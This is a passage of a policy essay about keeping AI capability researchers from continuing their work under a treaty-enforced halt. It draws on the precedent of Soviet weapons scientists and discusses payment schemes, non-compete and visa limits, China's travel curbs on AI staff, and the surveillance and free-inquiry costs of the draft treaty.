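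Punishment can strengthen loyalty by changing *m* as well. An engineer who joined a programme for the money may come to see it as his country's defence after a foreign government kills his friend. He may feel ashamed to leave, so the moral feeling that might once have made him refuse keeps him at work. This is more likely for an Iranian working in Iran than for a German on a contract in Egypt. Shimon Peres, Israel's deputy defence minister at the time of the Egyptian programme, later said that most of the foreign experts there were in it for the money, and he urged Austria to contact its citizens directly and bring them home. Bruno Kreisky, Austria's foreign minister, told his cabinet that the Austrians would return more readily if the tax laws let them bring their earnings home.

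## Would alternatives or deterrence work on AI researchers?

Good alternative jobs and the threat of punishment would probably stop few AI researchers today, because capability research is legal and hardly any other job pays as well. Both could work much better after a legally enforced halt. Researchers would then be much closer to the position of the Soviet weapons scientists, because they would have lost their old jobs and anyone who hired them to continue the work would be breaking the law.

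### Soviet scientists then, AI researchers now

| | Soviet weapons scientists, 1992 | AI researchers, late 2026 | AI researchers after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Collapsed | Soaring | Old jobs gone, but many have large savings |
| Tempting employer | A foreign state | Their present, lawful employer | A secret project, or a country outside the agreement |
| Physical bottleneck | Uranium or plutonium, mostly in state hands | Chips, which companies already own | Chips under inspection, if governments can find them |
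| Copying the product | Each bomb needs new nuclear material | A trained model is a computer file | Existing models can still leak |
| Law | Secrecy and export laws forbade sales | Capability research is legal | The research is a crime |

The biggest difference between Soviet weapons scientists and AI researchers is who the tempting employer is. A Soviet physicist who considered working for Iran faced leaving his relatives and country for a job his government might punish him for taking. An AI researcher usually already works for the employer that tempts her. Attachment to home and colleagues, which helped keep Soviet experts away from weapons buyers, therefore helps keep AI researchers in capability research. The AI researcher's closest Soviet counterpart is a well-paid bomb designer at Sarov in 1985, when no redirection programme existed. The restraint of unpaid scientists in the 1990s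 is thus poor evidence that she would give up her job.

A halt would change a researcher's choice to one between obeying the law and joining a secret project, roughly the choice Soviet scientists faced. The ISTC could transform a Soviet scientist's family finances with $20 a day because institutes had stopped paying wages. Many former AI researchers, however, would have millions in savings, even if a halt had sharply reduced the value of their shares. A foreign salary would therefore tempt them less than it tempted a hungry physicist, but a grant would also influence them less. Interesting work might matter more to them than pay.

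Chips could be a bottleneck for AI, as uranium and plutonium are for bombs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for making advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. A researcher who fled to a country without such chips would be like a bomb designer without plutonium. But companies already own huge numbers of AI chips, which inspectors would first have to find.

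Better training methods can also make limits on chips less effective. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of improvement that cuts the computing needed by two-thirds a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 14 in six years. Their proposed agreement would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, so a small group could then train that model without exceeding the limit. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict researchers as well as chips.

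A trained model is also much easier to steal than a bomb. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025 that algorithmic secrets, and potentially the models themselves, were poorly secured and could easily cross borders. A buyer with the file would still need some chips to run the model, but not the tacit knowledge of the people who trained it. A system administrator with the right passwords may therefore pose a greater risk of this kind of leak than a brilliant researcher.

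### What the draft treaty would do with researchers

In a research agenda of about 400 questions, Barnett and Scher ask for historical cases in which scientists avoided certain research, and give the former Soviet nuclear scientists as an example. They also ask how to ensure that experts aren't working on dangerous AI, perhaps through monitoring that protects their privacy. They call human expertise "a critical node" that governments have neglected in favour of chips and security, but add that AI may eventually make human experts largely obsolete, in which case controlling them would achieve little.

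Six months later, Scher and colleagues used the Soviet precedent in their draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1. Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Article IX sets out how governments would check that people had stopped doing this research.

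Under Article IX, each country would put a domestic agency in charge of its researchers. The agency would get to know people who work close to the restricted topics, explain the limits to them and punish violations severely enough to deter others. It would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. For example, a researcher trying to improve how models read cancer scans might find a way to train any model with a tenth of the computing power. She would report it to the agency, which would keep it from spreading and inform the treaty's technical body.

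That body would develop international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now do related work, and each person's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The body could also monitor where these people work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers.

Article X would protect people who report violations. Governments would void any secrecy agreement that prevented such reports, and would offer the people reporting and their families asylum and safe passage. The notes to Article IX also suggest paying them.

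Interviews can't reliably expose good liars, but a large secret project needs many of them. Suppose each member of a project has a 5 percent chance each year of revealing it, by accident or on purpose. If these chances are independent, a team of 50 has an 8 percent chance of staying secret for a year, while a team of three has an 86 percent chance. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large efforts, but acknowledge that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

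The notes to Article IX cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. The comparison is loose because the ISTC checked how scientists spent the days it paid for and did not track people who left their institutes, such as Vyacheslav Danilenko.

According to the notes, the ISTC also shows that incentives can complement penalties for experts who lose their jobs because of the treaty. That is a fairer use of the precedent, although evaluations of the ISTC support only a modest effect. But neither Article VIII nor Article IX provides these experts with a job or a salary. The draft describes the interviews and audits in some detail and leaves the incentives to later negotiation.

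Scher and colleagues also cite Operation Paperclip, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. But many of those engineers kept building rockets, so the example shows that money can change whom experts work for, not that it can make them stop.

A rough calculation shows how incentives and penalties could work together after a halt. Suppose a secret project offers a former researcher $3 million a year, she has no moral objection, and she values avoiding the punishment at $20 million. If her lawful job pays $400,000, she will refuse only if she thinks her yearly chance of being caught exceeds 13 percent. If the lawful job paid $1 million, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. Giving 5,000 people that raise would cost $3 billion a year. Governments could probably get the same effect for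 much less by raising the chance of detection by three percentage points.

Giving a researcher an ordinary job would still be useful, partly because her colleagues would notice if she disappeared. It would also keep her from becoming bitter towards the people enforcing the halt.

The draft doesn't specify the size of the penalties. Its notes mention the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest that governments could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. As with the Khan network, harsh sentences will deter few people who don't expect to be caught.

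### Paying researchers to stop

Some people want to start paying capability researchers to do something else before there is a treaty. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a forum post from around April 2022, proposes giving the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment. Anyone who found a solution that alignment researchers couldn't fault would get another $100 million. According to the post, they would probably fail, but this would be an advantage because people who had struggled with the problem for three months would be more likely to believe it was hard.

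The scheme would cost $1 billion, excluding the prize. Commenters worried that it would leave a thousand people with reasons to think they had solved alignment, because nobody has defined the problem precisely. They also pointed out that companies might threaten to fire anyone who accepted, and that employment contracts rarely let staff take three months off without permission. One suggested staggering the leave over two years, with an eighth of the researchers off at a time. According to the post itself, the attention could make more people want to be the first to build human-level AI.

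The post assumes that all but about 20 very highly paid industry researchers would take the million. That is less certain now. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million in 2025, or $375,000 over three months, so the offer would still be generous to a researcher whose employer let her return. But if she were dismissed, she would also lose her unvested equity, which at Anthropic's offering price averaged about $16 million per employee.

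*Recruit the World's Best for AGI Alignment*, another forum proposal, suggests paying people such as Nobel Prize winners and the most sought-after engineers as much as top athletes to work on alignment for perhaps a year. Their pay wouldn't depend on results. The plan is mainly meant to bring new talent into alignment, but a capability researcher who received such an offer would have an alternative that competed with her current job on both pay and prestige.

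Paying people to stay out of capability research for as long as the danger lasts would cost more.

| Who gets paid | Payment per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 respected researchers | $1 million for three months | $1 billion once |
| 500 key researchers | $10 million a year | $5 billion a year |
| 5,000 technical staff | $2 million a year | $10 billion a year |
| Those 5,000 and 10,000 possible replacements | $2 million a year | $30 billion a year |
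| 5,000 technical staff after a halt | $300,000 a year | $1.5 billion a year |

Ten billion dollars a year is about 15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the sum is not absurd for an industry of this size. It is also nearly 13 times what the ISTC spent on projects from 1994 to 2007.

The most serious problem with paying researchers to quit while the work is still legal is that their employers would replace them. If 500 key researchers took the money, their employers would promote others and offer higher pay to attract more. A commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* put the number of replacement-level AI researchers at well over 10,000. Paying those researchers to quit too would create more vacancies.

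The payments could even draw people into the field. A physics student who learned that AI researchers get $2 million a year for stopping would have a strong incentive to become one. The organisers could remove this incentive by paying only people who had done capability research before they announced the scheme. George Soros's foundation did something similar when it judged Soviet scientists by papers they had already published. But companies would still have vacancies to fill.

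The first researchers to accept a paid alternative would probably be those who already had doubts about building advanced AI. Some of them would have left anyway, so paying them would change nothing. Losing the rest would leave AI companies with staff who were less worried.

A contract to stay away would also be hard to enforce. California, where many AI researchers live, voids most agreements that stop a person from working in a lawful profession. A sponsor could instead pay monthly and stop if the researcher returned to capability work. This would avoid lawsuits, but the researcher could still advise a company in secret or give up the payments for a better offer. Researchers could also threaten to return unless the sponsor paid more. A halt would remove part of the legal difficulty, because capability research would no longer be a lawful profession.

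It isn't clear who would pay. An AI company has no reason to fund the loss of its own staff unless its rivals do the same. Voters might resent a government that gave $2 million a year to people already rich, and few donors could afford $10 billion every year. After a halt, the sponsor would no longer have to outbid the AI companies. Employers in fields such as drug discovery might then pay much of the $1.5 billion, because they would get useful work in return.

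Some forum users have suggested buying AI companies and closing their capability projects. Buying Anthropic at its listing price and OpenAI at its latest valuation would cost about $2.3 trillion, and every other developer would continue its work.

### Existing limits on movement

AI researchers already face limits on where they can work, though governments and companies introduced them for reasons other than safety. British courts enforce non-compete terms they consider reasonable, which bar people from joining a rival for a time. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to such terms for up to a year, and that some were paid not to work during that time. The researchers can return to capability research when the period ends.

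Chinese law lets employers impose non-compete terms of up to two years on senior staff and others who know trade secrets, if they pay compensation. California bans nearly all such terms, so researchers there can usually change employers immediately.

Visas also limit researchers' choices. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some are now citizens or permanent residents, but those on H-1B visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose or leave a job. Today this limit discourages them from resigning. After a halt, it could force laid-off experts to leave the country just when the government most wanted to keep track of them. A longer grace period, or a visa for people moving into permitted research, would be an easy way to prevent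 this. Barnett and Scher also ask whether countries in a halt should change their immigration laws to attract and keep experts.

China has gone furthest in restricting AI researchers' travel. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* notes that the government already limited foreign trips by nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and executives of state-owned companies. In 2026 it extended these limits to private AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Employers were also asking top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private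 firms*.

In September, Chinese authorities began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who weren't sure whether the requirement covered the families of everyone already under travel limits. Experts whose relatives stay behind have a strong reason to return.

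Separate exit rules that took effect on September 15 allow officials to stop people from leaving if they endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who break the law abroad in ways that harm national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Central government departments can impose these bans, and provincial governments can do so once a Chinese embassy or consulate has verified the conduct, according to a summary by the human rights group HRIC (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the authorities can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

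These limits show that a government can quickly restrict the movement of a small group of AI experts without an international agreement, though the limits don't stop anyone from sending a file. They are meant to protect China's technology and help it compete, so they probably do nothing to slow capability research inside China.

China is trying to attract foreign scientists with a new visa and generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. Few researchers have moved to China so far. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) says that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. If the United States stopped capability research and China didn't, that ratio could change quickly.

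### Surveillance, free inquiry and flight

A government that tracks AI researchers could also use that power to silence critics or favour certain companies. Scher and colleagues accept that states could abuse parts of their plan, but think the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. They suggest keeping the agency's powers narrow and transparent, and sharing control among several countries.

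The argument depends on the agreement actually preventing superintelligence, and it would do little to reassure a researcher whose government misuses its powers. An official would oversee her interview to prevent misconduct, but that official's presence could also make her afraid to reveal a secret government project. Article X would forbid governments to retaliate by restricting a whistleblower's movement and would offer asylum, but a Chinese researcher without a passport could hardly use that offer.

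The more people had the relevant skills, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be. If each interview took one day a year and an interviewer worked 220 days, 23 interviewers could cover the 5,000 technical staff and about 320 could cover the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. But Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Covering ten million would take about 45,000 interviewers and a much more oppressive system. The plan is therefore far easier to accept while few people have the skills to build advanced AI.

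The research ban also threatens free inquiry. Article VIII would prohibit countries from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Scher and colleagues call such bans "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips would fail if methods kept improving. The invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Another advance of that size could undermine the agreement with little warning.

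The treaty would still allow work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robotics. This would leave many researchers with interesting work, but the boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a medical model may also train a general one. The treaty's technical body would set the boundary and could change it later. A cautious university might stop any research close to the boundary, so the ban could discourage much more research than it prohibited.

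American courts might not accept such a ban either. US law treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled on whether this was constitutional. AI researchers would have good reason to bring the question back to court.

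Researchers could also move to a country that hadn't signed. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They think the two governments could persuade nearly every other country to join. The coalition would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions or disrupt a dangerous project.

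This answer is good for a country that has few chips, but much weaker for one that bought a large stock before refusing to sign, because even a few dozen experienced researchers might be very valuable there. Experts could also help such a country without moving there. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee in a second remotely operates chips in a third. Their draft would make each government responsible for the part of the work on its own territory, but a government that hadn't signed could ignore it.
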